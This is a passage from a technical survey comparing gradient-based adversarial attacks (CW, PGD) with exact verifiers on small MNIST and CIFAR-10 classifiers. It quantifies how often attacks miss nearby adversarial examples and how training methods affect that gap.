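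The gap varied a lot between individual searches. In many of them, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one CW found. At 40%, the attack's example is 1.67 times as far away as the nearest one. On the adversarially trained network, Reluplex improved on CW by 21% to 47% for the digit 9. Carlini and colleagues attribute these failures to gradient descent settling in a local minimum.

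They also noticed that when CW did badly on one target digit, it often did badly on other targets for the same image. Any wrong digit counts in a robustness test, so an attacker can try all nine targets. If the failures were independent, at least one of those attempts would probably get close to the optimum. Because the failures tend to occur together, trying more targets helps less.

### What the timeouts do to the averages

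Reluplex timed out on 52 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network. For those searches, Carlini and colleagues recorded the closest adversarial example known at that point, which may be hardly closer than the one CW supplied. The table implies a mean improvement of only about 1.9% on these 52 searches, which lowers the average from 11.6% on the completed searches to 6.0% overall. The small improvement is not evidence that CW was nearly optimal on the unfinished searches, because the true nearest adversarial example may be much closer than the one recorded.

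The 11.6% figure also has a selection problem, because it covers only the searches that Reluplex finished. On the ordinary network, CW's examples were 0.042 away on average in the finished searches and about 0.078 away in the unfinished ones. Reluplex therefore finished mainly where an adversarial example was close by, and nobody knows whether CW overshoots by the same percentage elsewhere. The figure for the adversarially trained network is more reliable because only nine searches were unfinished.

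It is odd that Reluplex finished many more searches on that network, since the distances there were about five times as large and a larger ball usually makes verification harder. Carlini and colleagues checked whether adversarial training had made the network closer to linear. They counted the ReLUs that switch on or off between each image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the two networks. But this count compares only two points per image and doesn't show how many ReLUs are unstable over the whole ball, so their explanation, greater linearity, may still be right.

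They repeated the experiment with l1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixels. This requires an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. Reluplex finished only 6 searches on the ordinary network, too few to support a firm conclusion. It finished 64 on the adversarially trained network, where the mean improvement was 6.3%.

### Did adversarial training really help?

If CW needs a larger perturbation to fool the adversarially trained network, the nearest adversarial examples may be further away, or CW may be worse at finding them. Exact distances are needed to tell which, because the attack's results alone are consistent with both explanations.

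Reluplex finished 35 searches on both the original network and the adversarially trained one. In these, adversarial training raised the mean minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, so the robustness was real, at least on this network and these images. In 7 of the 35 searches, however, the nearest adversarial example was on average 12.8% closer after adversarial training.

The factor of 4.2 probably doesn't hold for all 90 searches, because the 35 include few of the cases where the ordinary network was already hard to fool. Across all 90, the mean distance CW found rose by a factor of 3.5. The direction of the effect seems to hold more widely. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, used verifiers to estimate how large a perturbation each input can withstand, and found that adversarial training significantly improved the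 distribution of these values in most cases.

### Why a 12% overshoot looked reassuring

Carlini and colleagues argued that their results support the hypothesis of Mądry and colleagues that first-order attacks are close to the best possible. If a gradient attack comes within 12% of the optimum, no future attack can find examples that are much closer on average. Adversarial training on such attacks would then prepare the network for something near the real worst case.

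They also argued that the adversarially trained network had not simply learned to defeat one attack. Over the 35 shared searches, Reluplex improved on CW by 12.3% on the ordinary network and 11.2% on the adversarially trained one. If adversarial training had worked by misleading gradient attacks, CW should have overshot by more on the adversarially trained network.

Both arguments are reasonable for estimating how far away adversarial examples are, but a small overshoot can change the result of a robustness test at a fixed radius, which gives a yes or no for each image. Suppose the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.095 and the attack overshoots by 11.6%, finding one only at 0.106. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the image is not robust, but the attack finds no adversarial example.

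### From overshoot to attack gap

Let $d^*$ be an image's minimum distortion, and suppose that the attack always finds its example at $(1+r)\,d^*$. The attack misses an adversarial example at radius $\varepsilon$ exactly when

$$d^* \le \varepsilon < (1+r)\,d^*, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{1+r} < d^* \le \varepsilon$$

For $r = 0.116$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are the images whose minimum distortion is between 0.0896 and 0.1. Now let $F(\varepsilon)$ be the share of images with a minimum distortion of at most $\varepsilon$. This is the exact adversarial error at that radius, if images that the network misclassifies from the start count as having a distance of zero. The attack gap is then

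$$F(\varepsilon) - F\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1+r}\right)$$

The gap therefore depends on both the overshoot and how many images have their nearest adversarial example just inside the ball. Suppose two networks each have an exact adversarial error of 50% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the attack overshoots by 11.6% on both. If the first network's minimum distortions are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, the gap is about 5 percentage points. If the second network's are spread evenly from 0.08 to 0.12, the gap is about 26 points, and the attack finds fewer than half of the failures. The gap would be zero on a network with no minimum distortions between 0.0896 and 0.1.

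A large overshoot can be harmless. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.02 and the attack finds one at 0.04, it has overshot by 100%, but it still correctly shows that an adversarial example exists within $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The formula should be used carefully when the distances come from CW. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, point out that PGD tries to cause an error within a fixed set of perturbations, not to find the nearest adversarial example. So if the nearest example CW finds is at distance 0.106, PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ may still succeed by finding a different one at 0.098. The relevant distance for PGD is the smallest radius at which it succeeds.

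### Other small networks

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives exact and CW distances for two even smaller MNIST networks, one with two layers of 20 units and one with three. The distances are averages over 100 test images, with three kinds of target: the class with the second-highest probability (the runner-up), a random class, and the least likely class. The last column below is calculated from these averages.

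| Network | Target | Exact distance | CW distance | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | runner-up | 0.0415 | 0.0438 | 5.8% |
| Two layers | random | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 3.8% |
| Two layers | least likely | 0.1171 | 0.1224 | 4.5% |
| Three layers | runner-up | 0.0423 | 0.0479 | 13.0% |
| Three layers | random | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 18.9% |
| Three layers | least likely | 0.1045 | 0.1121 | 7.3% |

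CW overshot by more on the three-layer network for every kind of target. With only two networks, this is weak evidence that depth makes CW overshoot more. Gathering more evidence this way would be slow, because for random targets Reluplex took an average of 38 seconds per image on the two-layer network and 11.6 hours on the three-layer one. Weng and colleagues mention that CW usually found closer examples than PGD, so PGD's overshoot on these networks was probably larger than the table shows.

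Two more comparisons use l2 distance, the straight-line distance between two images, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those above. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) ran CW on 50 MNIST images and computed the exact distances by mixed-integer programming. On a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, CW overshot the exact distance by 2.7% on average and by 45% in the worst case. On a network with hidden layers of 50 and 15 units, it overshot by 6.9% on average and again by 45% in the worst case.

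Jordan and colleagues computed exact distances to the nearest adversarial example with their method, GeoCert. It divides the space of images into the regions where the network is linear and explores them outwards from the original image, always crossing the nearest unexplored border. The first border it reaches where the prediction changes is therefore the nearest one. They tested it on two networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, one with hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 units and one with two hidden layers of 20. The mean l-infinity distances were 0.191 and 0.187, and a mixed-integer solver gave the same values.

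Jordan and colleagues give no attack distances for these two networks. They compare GeoCert with CW only in l2 distance, where GeoCert's examples were 31.6% closer on average, so CW overshot by roughly 46%. Croce and Hein found a far smaller overshoot with the same attack, also in l2 distance. The cause of the difference is hard to determine because Jordan and colleagues do not name the network. It may be tuning, since they note that CW can waste many steps moving back towards the original image unless its step sizes are well chosen.

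### Most images are easy and some are not

Croce and Hein also plotted the overshoot for each image. On the network with one hidden layer, CW was close to optimal on about 70% of the images and clearly worse on the other 30%, so very few images had an overshoot near the 2.7% average.

How close a missed adversarial example can be depends on how the overshoot is spread across images. If an attack overshot by 11.6% on every image, it would miss only borderline cases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with the nearest adversarial example no closer than 0.0896. If it instead were perfect on 70% of images and overshot by 39% on the rest, the average would be about the same, but it could miss examples as close as 0.072. On the first imaginary network above, with distances spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, the gap would then be about 4 points instead of 5, but many of the missed images would have adversarial examples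 well inside the ball.

### The overshoot of PGD itself

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, measured PGD's overshoot directly. They trained nine small MNIST networks and nine small CIFAR-10 networks, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each, and tested each on more than 2,200 images. For every image, they ran PGD at smaller and smaller radii, with 5,000 steps per run, and then used binary search to find the smallest radius at which it succeeded. They computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

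PGD overshot the nearest adversarial example by an average of 11.0% on the MNIST networks and 19.4% on the CIFAR-10 networks. The MNIST figure is close to what Carlini and colleagues had found for CW. On 52% of the MNIST images and 77% of the CIFAR-10 images, the overshoot was less than 1/255, the smallest possible change to a pixel in a standard 8-bit image. But radii on CIFAR-10 are also small, and Marro and Lombardi used 2/255 for adversarial training. If an image's nearest adversarial example is at 1.8/255, a PGD attack that overshoots by 19.4% finds one only at about 2.15/255, so it misses the one within the 2/255 radius.

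These averages exclude the cases where MIPVerify could not prove it had found the nearest example (about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10). The CIFAR-10 networks were also poor classifiers, with accuracies between 32% and 56%, so the 19.4% average may not apply to better ones.

Marro and Lombardi also combined seven methods, including PGD and CW, by keeping the closest example that any of them found. This reduced the mean overshoot to 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. On all six architectures, the combined attacks overshot by more when the network was adversarially trained. On one MNIST architecture, the overshoot rose from 4.5% to 8.8%. Carlini and colleagues found no such difference, but they had only one architecture and 35 shared searches, so their conclusion that adversarial training does not make attacks less accurate now looks doubtful.

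Marro and Lombardi found that the attack distances followed the exact distances closely. A linear fit for PGD alone explained about 97% of the variance on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. They therefore suggest correcting for the overshoot. If an attack always overshot by 11%, running it at $1.11\,\varepsilon$ would succeed on exactly the images that are not robust at $\varepsilon$.

This correction could give a good estimate of adversarial error, but fitting it requires exact distances, which are available only for small networks. A good fit over all images is also weak evidence that the correction is accurate for images whose distance is close to the radius $\varepsilon$, which matter most. When distances vary widely from image to image, a line can explain nearly all of the variance and still be off by 10% for one of these images, which is enough to change whether it is counted as having an adversarial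 example within $\varepsilon$.

On larger networks, a better attack can still reveal part of the overshoot. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) extended Croce and Hein's earlier attack to large networks and compared it with PGD and CW. The new attack gave similar robust accuracy in some cases and significantly lower robust accuracy in others. Where it was lower, PGD and CW had missed adversarial examples inside the ball, but without exact distances we can't tell how many more the new attack missed.

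## Exact robust accuracy compared with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Distances to the nearest adversarial example only indirectly indicate how many adversarial examples PGD misses at a fixed radius. Counting them directly requires running PGD and a complete verifier on the same images at the same radius, preferably on a whole test set, because a small sample can easily be unrepresentative. Mixed-integer verification was at first too slow for a whole test set. *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng and Tedrake, 2017), an early version of the work, covered ten digits and two networks with 60 and 72 ReLUs, and did not include PGD. Its slowest searches took more than 30,000 seconds. With the tighter bounds of the later versions, Tjeng and colleagues verified all 10,000 MNIST test images on a network with 4,804 ReLUs in about ten hours.

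### Five networks with no undecided images

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD's result on each network with the verifier's, allowing the verifier up to 1,200 seconds per image. The verifier finished every image within that limit on five networks, so their adversarial error is known exactly.

Four of the five have the same small convolutional architecture, with layers of 16 and 32 filters followed by a fully connected layer of 100 units. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained the first of these for a radius of 0.1. They used certified training, with a bound from the triangle relaxation. Solving a linear program for every training image would take too long, so they used linear programming duality. Every minimisation problem has a dual maximisation problem, and any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints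 gives a lower bound on the original minimum, even if it is not the best solution. One backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution.

Tjeng and colleagues used Wong and Kolter's code to train the same architecture again for radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The fifth network has two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs and was adversarially trained at a radius of 0.15 but tested at 0.1.

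In the table, an image is "attackable" if the network classifies it correctly but its perturbation ball contains an adversarial example. The last three columns come from subtracting and dividing the published error rates.

| Network and training | ε | Error without attack | PGD error | Exact error | Attackable images | Missed by PGD | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 249 | 27 | 11% |
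| Small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 645 | 114 | 18% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 1,439 | 309 | 21% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 2,285 | 976 | 43% |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 572 | 71 | 12% |

In the first row, the network misclassifies 189 of the 10,000 digits without any perturbation. The number of errors rises to 411 with PGD and to 438 with the verifier. So 249 correctly classified digits had an adversarial example within the ball, and PGD found one for 222 of them. Subtracting the counts is valid because the verifier found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD did. Tjeng and colleagues describe the verifier's 4.38% error rate as the first exact adversarial error for an MNIST classifier at this radius.

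For the network in the last row, an earlier version of the paper gives an exact error of 9.68%, six images fewer than in the table. Using that figure would lower PGD's share of misses only from 12.4% to 11.5%.

### Choosing what to divide by

The attack gap in percentage points depends on both the number of attackable images and the share of them that PGD misses. Between the networks for 0.2 and 0.3, the gap nearly tripled, from 1.14 to 3.09 points, mostly because the number of attackable images more than doubled. The share that PGD missed rose only from 18% to 21%. Between the networks for 0.3 and 0.4, however, that share doubled.

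The fairest measure of PGD is the share of attackable images for which it finds an adversarial example. Dividing by the total adversarial error would overstate its success, because that total includes digits that the network gets wrong without an attack. At 0.4, those digits make up more than half of the exact error, so PGD missed more than a fifth of the attackable images even though its error is 80% of the exact error. Robust images are also left out, because they have no adversarial examples to find.

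How strongly a failed PGD attack suggests robustness depends on the share of surviving images that are not robust. On the certified network at 0.1, 9,589 images survived PGD and only 27 of them had an adversarial example, or about one in 355. At 0.4, 976 of the 6,078 survivors had one, or about one in six. A failed attack on a single image was thus strong evidence of robustness at 0.1 and rather weak evidence at 0.4, though most survivors were robust in both cases.

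The smaller counts also make the rates less certain. If the test digits are a random sample of similar digits, 27 misses out of 249 are consistent with a true rate between about 8% and 15%. The difference between 11% and 12% in the table could therefore be due to chance, but the 43% at a radius of 0.4 is clearly higher than all the other rates.

### Missed attacks or loose proofs?

At 0.1, most of the disagreement between PGD and Wong and Kolter's relaxation, an incomplete verifier, came from loose proofs rather than missed attacks. The relaxation guaranteed an error of at most 5.82%, and PGD found an error of 4.11%, which left 171 images undecided. The complete verifier found adversarial examples for 27 of them and proved the other 144 (about 84%) robust.

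The balance changed at larger radii:

| ε | PGD error | Exact error | Bound from relaxation | Part of the difference due to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 42% |

PGD was closer to the exact error than the relaxation was in all four cases. This gives some support to the common practice of treating PGD's result as the better estimate when no exact result is available. The support is weaker at 0.4, where the exact error is not far from the middle of the interval. These networks were also trained to make this relaxation tight, so PGD's advantage over it could be larger on other networks.

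### Networks with undecided images

On each of the other networks, the verifier timed out on at least one image, so the exact error is known only to within an interval. PGD's share of misses is lowest if all undecided images are robust and highest if none are.

| Data | Network and training | ε | Error without attack | PGD error | Exact error lies between | Share missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
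| MNIST | Small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% and 7.21% | 3% to 50% |
| MNIST | One layer of 500, certified | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% and 30.81% | 28% to 72% |
| MNIST | Large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73% and 2.74% | 7% to 8% |
| MNIST | Large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12% and 24.19% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% and 50.20% | 15% to 18% |
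| CIFAR-10 | Residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% and 77.60% | 18% to 23% |

The first row matters most for comparing training methods. The network in that row has the same architecture as the certified network in the earlier table, but Tjeng and colleagues trained it adversarially. Under PGD at 0.1, the two networks have errors of 4.10% and 4.11%, a difference of one image in 10,000. A researcher who saw only the PGD and clean errors would probably prefer the adversarially trained network, since it makes half as many mistakes on unperturbed digits.

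The exact results leave open whether the certified or the adversarially trained network is more robust, so they don't support calling the two tied. The certified network's error is 4.38%. The adversarially trained network's error is between 4.21%, which would make it slightly more robust, and 7.21%, which would make it much less robust. The range comes from 300 undecided images, and if more than 17 of them have an adversarial example, the certified network is more robust. PGD found no adversarial example for any of the 300, and neither did the verifier's own search within 20 minutes, so most of them may well be robust. But these were the hardest images to settle, and 17 is less than 6% of them.

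At a perturbation size of 0.3, PGD overstated the difference in robustness between two networks for which the verifier's results were nearly exact. Under PGD, the large convolutional network had an error of 19.70% and the small one 22.70%, a gap of 3.0 points. The actual gap was only 1.6 or 1.7 points. PGD ranked the networks correctly but almost doubled the gap because it missed 34% of the attackable images on the large network and 21% on the small one.

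### A network that is hard to attack and hard to verify

The widest interval in the table is for the network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained for a radius of 0.1 in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. They minimised a bound from a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the ReLUs with constraints on a matrix and captures some relationships between units that a separate triangle relaxation of each ReLU cannot. Their certificates guaranteed an error of at most about 35%. Tjeng and colleagues lowered this bound to 30.81% and raised the demonstrated error from PGD's 11.51% to 14.36%.

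PGD therefore missed at least 285 attackable images on this network, or 28% of those known to be attackable. That is more than twice the share it missed on either of the fully decided networks at the same radius.

The two kinds of certificate partly complement each other. The semidefinite method certified 372 images on which the mixed-integer verifier ran out of time. Counting these images as robust lowers the upper bound on the error from 30.81% to 27.09%, and the largest share of that error that PGD could have missed from 72% to 68%.

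A further experiment suggests that the true share is well below that. When the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's were set to zero, the verifier narrowed the network's adversarial error to between 15.03% and 18.26%. If the original network has a similar adversarial error, most of its undecided images are robust and PGD missed between 28% and 48% of the attackable images. This is only an indication, because removing weights can change a network's robustness. With 90% of the first layer's weights removed, the verifier demonstrated an error of 17.97%, well above the 14.36% it demonstrated on the original.

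Tjeng and colleagues required every perturbed pixel to stay between 0 and 1, so their PGD error for this network is very different from the one Raghunathan and colleagues had published. Without that limit, PGD searches a larger set of images. A PGD error and an exact error are comparable only if both use the same set.

### The CIFAR-10 results

The verifier left 36 of the 10,000 images undecided on the small CIFAR-10 network and 31 on the residual network, in which some connections skip over layers. The radii are much smaller than on MNIST. A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by less than 0.01, and a radius of 8/255 by about 0.03.

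PGD's error was close to the exact error in percentage points on both networks, and only 0.8 to 1.1 points below it on the residual network. But the residual network misclassifies 73% of the images before any attack, which leaves few to attack. Of the correctly classified images, between 436 and 467 had adversarial examples, and PGD missed at least 77 of these, or about one in six. It missed a similar share on the small network. These results extend the MNIST finding to colour photographs, but only for certified networks with poor accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues did not include an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, so their results don't show how well PGD does on the kind of network that people most often use it to test.

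### Was the PGD attack strong enough?

The main objection to these miss rates is that a better PGD attack might have found many of the missed examples. We can't judge this without knowing how many steps and restarts the attack used. Tjeng and colleagues call PGD "a strong first-order attack" but don't state either number for the error rates in the tables. The front page of the documentation for MIPVerify, their released code, describes only the verifier.

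The paper gives the number of PGD steps used in training, 8 for the adversarially trained convolutional network and 200 for the network with two layers of 200 units, but not the number used in testing. A separate analysis grouped images by minimum distortion and measured how often PGD succeeded in each group. It used a single random starting point per image, and the paper notes that a more accurate estimate would need several. If the error rates in the tables came from the same runs, they involved no restarts.

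At a radius of 0.1, Wong and Kolter had already published a PGD error of 4.11% for their network, the same figure that Tjeng and colleagues give. Wong and Kolter don't state the number of steps or restarts with their results either. Tjeng and colleagues may have copied the figure, but they probably reproduced it, because they needed PGD's result for each image to say that their verifier succeeded on every image PGD broke. Which they did matters a little because the two papers give different errors for the unperturbed digits, 1.80% and 1.89%. That is a difference of nine images, and the finding at this radius is based on only 27 misses, far fewer than at larger radii.

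Weak PGD settings could produce gaps this large. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained for a radius of 0.3, a single PGD run missed at least 41% of the attackable images, judging by their results with 100 steps and 20 restarts, even though the run used a reasonable 40 steps. This is about twice the share that PGD missed on the small certified network at the same radius, and almost as high as the 43% at 0.4.

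On the certified network at 0.1, the number of steps probably mattered less. Wong and Kolter found that FGSM, which takes a single step, already gave an error of 3.93%. PGD's additional steps raised this by only 0.18 points, and the verifier raised it by another 0.27. A few more PGD steps are therefore unlikely to close the remaining gap, though restarts might.

The objection doesn't affect the exact errors, which don't depend on PGD, and the missed examples are still real. But the miss rates come from one attack with unknown settings, so they shouldn't be generalized to all PGD attacks. If that attack was weak, a well-tuned PGD would miss fewer examples. It would probably still miss some, since Marro and Lombardi's PGD found adversarial examples farther away than the nearest one even with 5,000 steps per run.

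### Why the rise from 11% to 43% is hard to interpret

Tjeng and colleagues observe that PGD misses adversarial examples for a larger share of test images at larger radii. However, they tested each radius on a different network, which had been through certified training for that radius, so the first table cannot separate the effect of the radius from the effect of the weights.

The four networks also differ in how well they classify unperturbed digits. The one trained for a radius of 0.1 misclassifies 2% of them, and the one trained for 0.4 misclassifies 26%. A radius of 0.4 is severe because it lets a white pixel fall to 0.6 and a black one rise to 0.4. At 0.5, the ball around every digit would include the same uniformly grey image, so no network could be robust on digits of two different classes. Training for a radius this close to the limit may have made the network unusually hard to attack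 with gradients, apart from any effect of the larger ball.

At a fixed radius, the share of attackable images that PGD misses depends heavily on the network. At 0.1, PGD missed 7% or 8% of them on the large convolutional network and at least 28% on the network with 500 ReLUs. At 0.3, it missed 21% on one certified convolutional network and 34% on another. These gaps are as large as most of the differences between radii in the first table.

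The unknown PGD settings leave open another possible explanation. If the attack used 40 steps of 0.01 at every radius, each pixel could move by at most 0.4 in total. At a radius of 0.1, this is enough to cross the widest possible range of values twice, but at 0.4 it covers only half of that range. The attack would then miss more examples at 0.4 because some pixels could not reach the values needed for an adversarial example. Steps proportional to the radius would avoid this problem.

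A fairer test of the radius's effect would attack a single network at several radii, with step sizes scaled to match, and compare each result with the exact error. Attacking all four networks at 0.1 would show the effect of training for a larger radius. This second experiment would take fairly little compute, since the verifier averaged only five to seven seconds per image on the three networks trained for 0.2 to 0.4, even at those larger radii.

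## How the gap depends on the way a network was trained

Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD missed very different shares of the attackable images on networks of similar size, so something other than size must matter. The effect of training is easier to see in the work of three later groups, which all trained versions of the same small convolutional architecture (16 filters, 32 filters, then 100 units) and compared PGD with a complete verifier on whole test sets.

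*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) used adversarial training with extra terms that make a network easier to verify. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) trained on interval bounds. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used adversarial training but replaced the ReLUs with units that output only 0 or 1. All figures in the table except the radius are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others.

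| Data | ε | Training | PGD attack | Accuracy without attack | PGD accuracy | Exact accuracy | Undecided | Attackable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | adversarial, easy to verify | 40 steps | 98.68 | 95.13 | 94.33 to 94.38 | 0.05 | 17 to 18 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | interval bounds | 200 steps, 10 restarts | 98.61 | 97.09 | 97.03 to 97.09 | up to 0.06 | up to 4 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | adversarial, binarized | 100 steps | 97.44 | 93.47 | 89.29 | 0 | 51 |
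| MNIST | 0.2 | adversarial, easy to verify | 40 steps | 98.10 | 93.14 | 89.79 to 89.98 | 0.19 | 39 to 40 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | adversarial, easy to verify | 40 steps | 97.33 | 92.05 | 80.68 to 81.70 | 1.02 | 66 to 68 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | interval bounds | 200 steps, 10 restarts | 95.41 | 90.91 | 89.75 to 90.91 | up to 1.16 | up to 20 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | adversarial, binarized | 100 steps | 94.31 | 80.70 | 66.42 | 0 | 51 |
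| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | adversarial, easy to verify | 40 steps | 61.12 | 49.92 | 45.93 to 47.79 | 1.86 | 16 to 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | interval bounds | 200 steps, 10 restarts | 60.46 | 46.05 | 43.57 to 46.05 | up to 2.48 | up to 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | adversarial, binarized | 100 steps | 46.58 | 33.70 | 26.13 | 0 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | adversarial, easy to verify | 40 steps | 40.45 | 26.78 | 20.27 to 22.74 | 2.47 | 23 to 32 |
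| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | interval bounds | 200 steps, 10 restarts | 38.37 | 29.58 | 27.07 to 29.58 | up to 2.51 | up to 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | adversarial, binarized | 100 steps | 37.75 | 24.60 | 18.93 | 0 | 30 |

Gowal and colleagues counted an image as attackable whenever their verifier could not settle it, and they did not report how many such images there were for these networks. Their rows therefore give only an upper bound on the share that PGD missed.

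The differences are largest on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. PGD missed at most a fifth of the attackable digits on the network trained on interval bounds, half on the binarized network, and two thirds on the network of Xiao and colleagues. However, Xiao and colleagues also used the weakest attack, with 40 steps and no mention of restarts. On the network that Mądry and colleagues trained for the same radius, 100 steps with 20 restarts lowered accuracy by 3.9 points more than a single 40-step run did. A similar drop on the network of Xiao and colleagues would still leave a gap of more than 6 points.

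### Penalising unstable ReLUs

Xiao and colleagues wanted to train networks that an exact verifier could finish checking. They started from adversarial training and made the weights sparser to speed up the solver. To do this, they penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values during training, then set every weight with an absolute value below 0.001 to zero. They also simplified ReLUs that nearly always behaved the same way. If a ReLU was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, they replaced it with zero, and if it was off for fewer than 10%, they let its input pass through unchanged.

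The last addition was a penalty on unstable ReLUs, which force the solver to branch. For a ReLU whose input has lower limit $l$ and upper limit $u$, the penalty is

$$-\tanh(1 + u \cdot l)$$

The product $u \cdot l$ is negative exactly when the ReLU is unstable. With $l = 1$ and $u = 3$, the ReLU is always on and the penalty is close to −1, its lowest value. With $l = -2$ and $u = 3$, the ReLU is unstable and the penalty is close to +1. The penalty is smooth, so it provides a gradient for training, which a count of unstable ReLUs would not. It is steepest at $u \cdot l = -1$ and almost flat at −6, so it mainly affects ReLUs that are already fairly close to stable.

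The limits come from interval arithmetic, with one improvement for ReLUs that are always on. Suppose a pixel $x$ between 0 and 1 feeds two units that compute $x + 2$ and $2 - x$. Ordinary interval arithmetic puts their sum between 3 and 5. Since both units are always on, the improved version can add the two formulas, cancel $x$, and get exactly 4. Both versions can count a stable ReLU as unstable but never the reverse, so the penalty covers every unstable ReLU.

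On MNIST, the penalty made solving 4 to 13 times faster than the other changes alone and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it made solving 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. These figures exclude the time spent computing bounds and building the program, which is often longer than the solving time. Including that time, the mean per MNIST digit at a radius of 0.1 fell from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, about a threefold speed-up.

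The penalty probably did not cause the large gap at 0.3. Without it, exact accuracy was between 77.99% and 83.83% and accuracy under PGD was 91.64%, so PGD still missed at least 56% of the attackable digits. The number of unstable ReLUs does not explain the gap either. The penalised networks for 0.1 and 0.3 both average about 101 unstable ReLUs per digit, yet PGD missed less than a fifth of the attackable digits on the first and about two thirds on the second.

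### Training on interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues used interval bound propagation to get a lower limit on the correct class's score and an upper limit on every other score. They computed the cross-entropy loss as if these limits were the network's scores, and mixed it with the loss on the original image. They had to increase the radius gradually from zero, because the network did not learn when training began at the full radius.

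Interval bounds are usually very loose, but training a network with them changed it so that they became tight. For the study's best MNIST network at a perturbation radius of 0.3, the interval bound guaranteed an error of at most 8.21%, and the mixed-integer solver lowered this only to 8.05%.

PGD came close to the verified results on their best networks, particularly at small radii:

| MNIST radius | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy | Attackable images missed |
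|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.89% | 97.77% | up to 10% |
| 0.2 | 96.10% | 95.52% | up to 21% |
| 0.3 | 93.88% | 91.95% | up to 30% |
| 0.4 | 89.66% | 85.12% | up to 34% |

The last three rows appear to describe a single network, since all three have a training radius of 0.4 and the same accuracy on unperturbed digits. If so, the share that PGD missed may have risen with the test radius with the weights fixed. But these shares are upper limits, and verification usually leaves more images undecided at a larger radius, so unfinished proofs could account for some of the rise.

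Gowal and colleagues also give an example of an image for which PGD missed an adversarial example. They trained a medium-sized network on interval bounds for a radius of 0.1 and attacked a handwritten "eight", the 1,365th image in the MNIST test set. After 200 PGD steps and 10 restarts, the network still classified the worst image PGD found as an "eight". The mixed-integer solver found another image within the same radius that the network classified as a "two".

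This example shows that PGD can fail with generous settings, even on a network trained to be verifiable, but it does not show that such failures are common. On a network of the same size trained for 0.2, PGD could fail this way at 0.1 on at most 12 of the 10,000 digits.

### Networks with step functions

Each hidden unit in Jia and Rinard's networks outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so these are not ReLU networks. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1, which means a unit only checks whether enough of its inputs are on or off. Jia and Rinard translated these checks into true-or-false constraints and extended a logic solver to handle them directly. The solver reached an answer for every image in the table, with an average solving time below 0.01 seconds.

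PGD is less effective on these networks because they use a step function, which is flat everywhere except at the jump. The gradient passed back to the pixels is therefore zero, and PGD would not move if it used the true gradient. The networks also round each pixel to a multiple of a fixed increment, 0.61 on MNIST, so many small changes to a pixel have no effect on the output.

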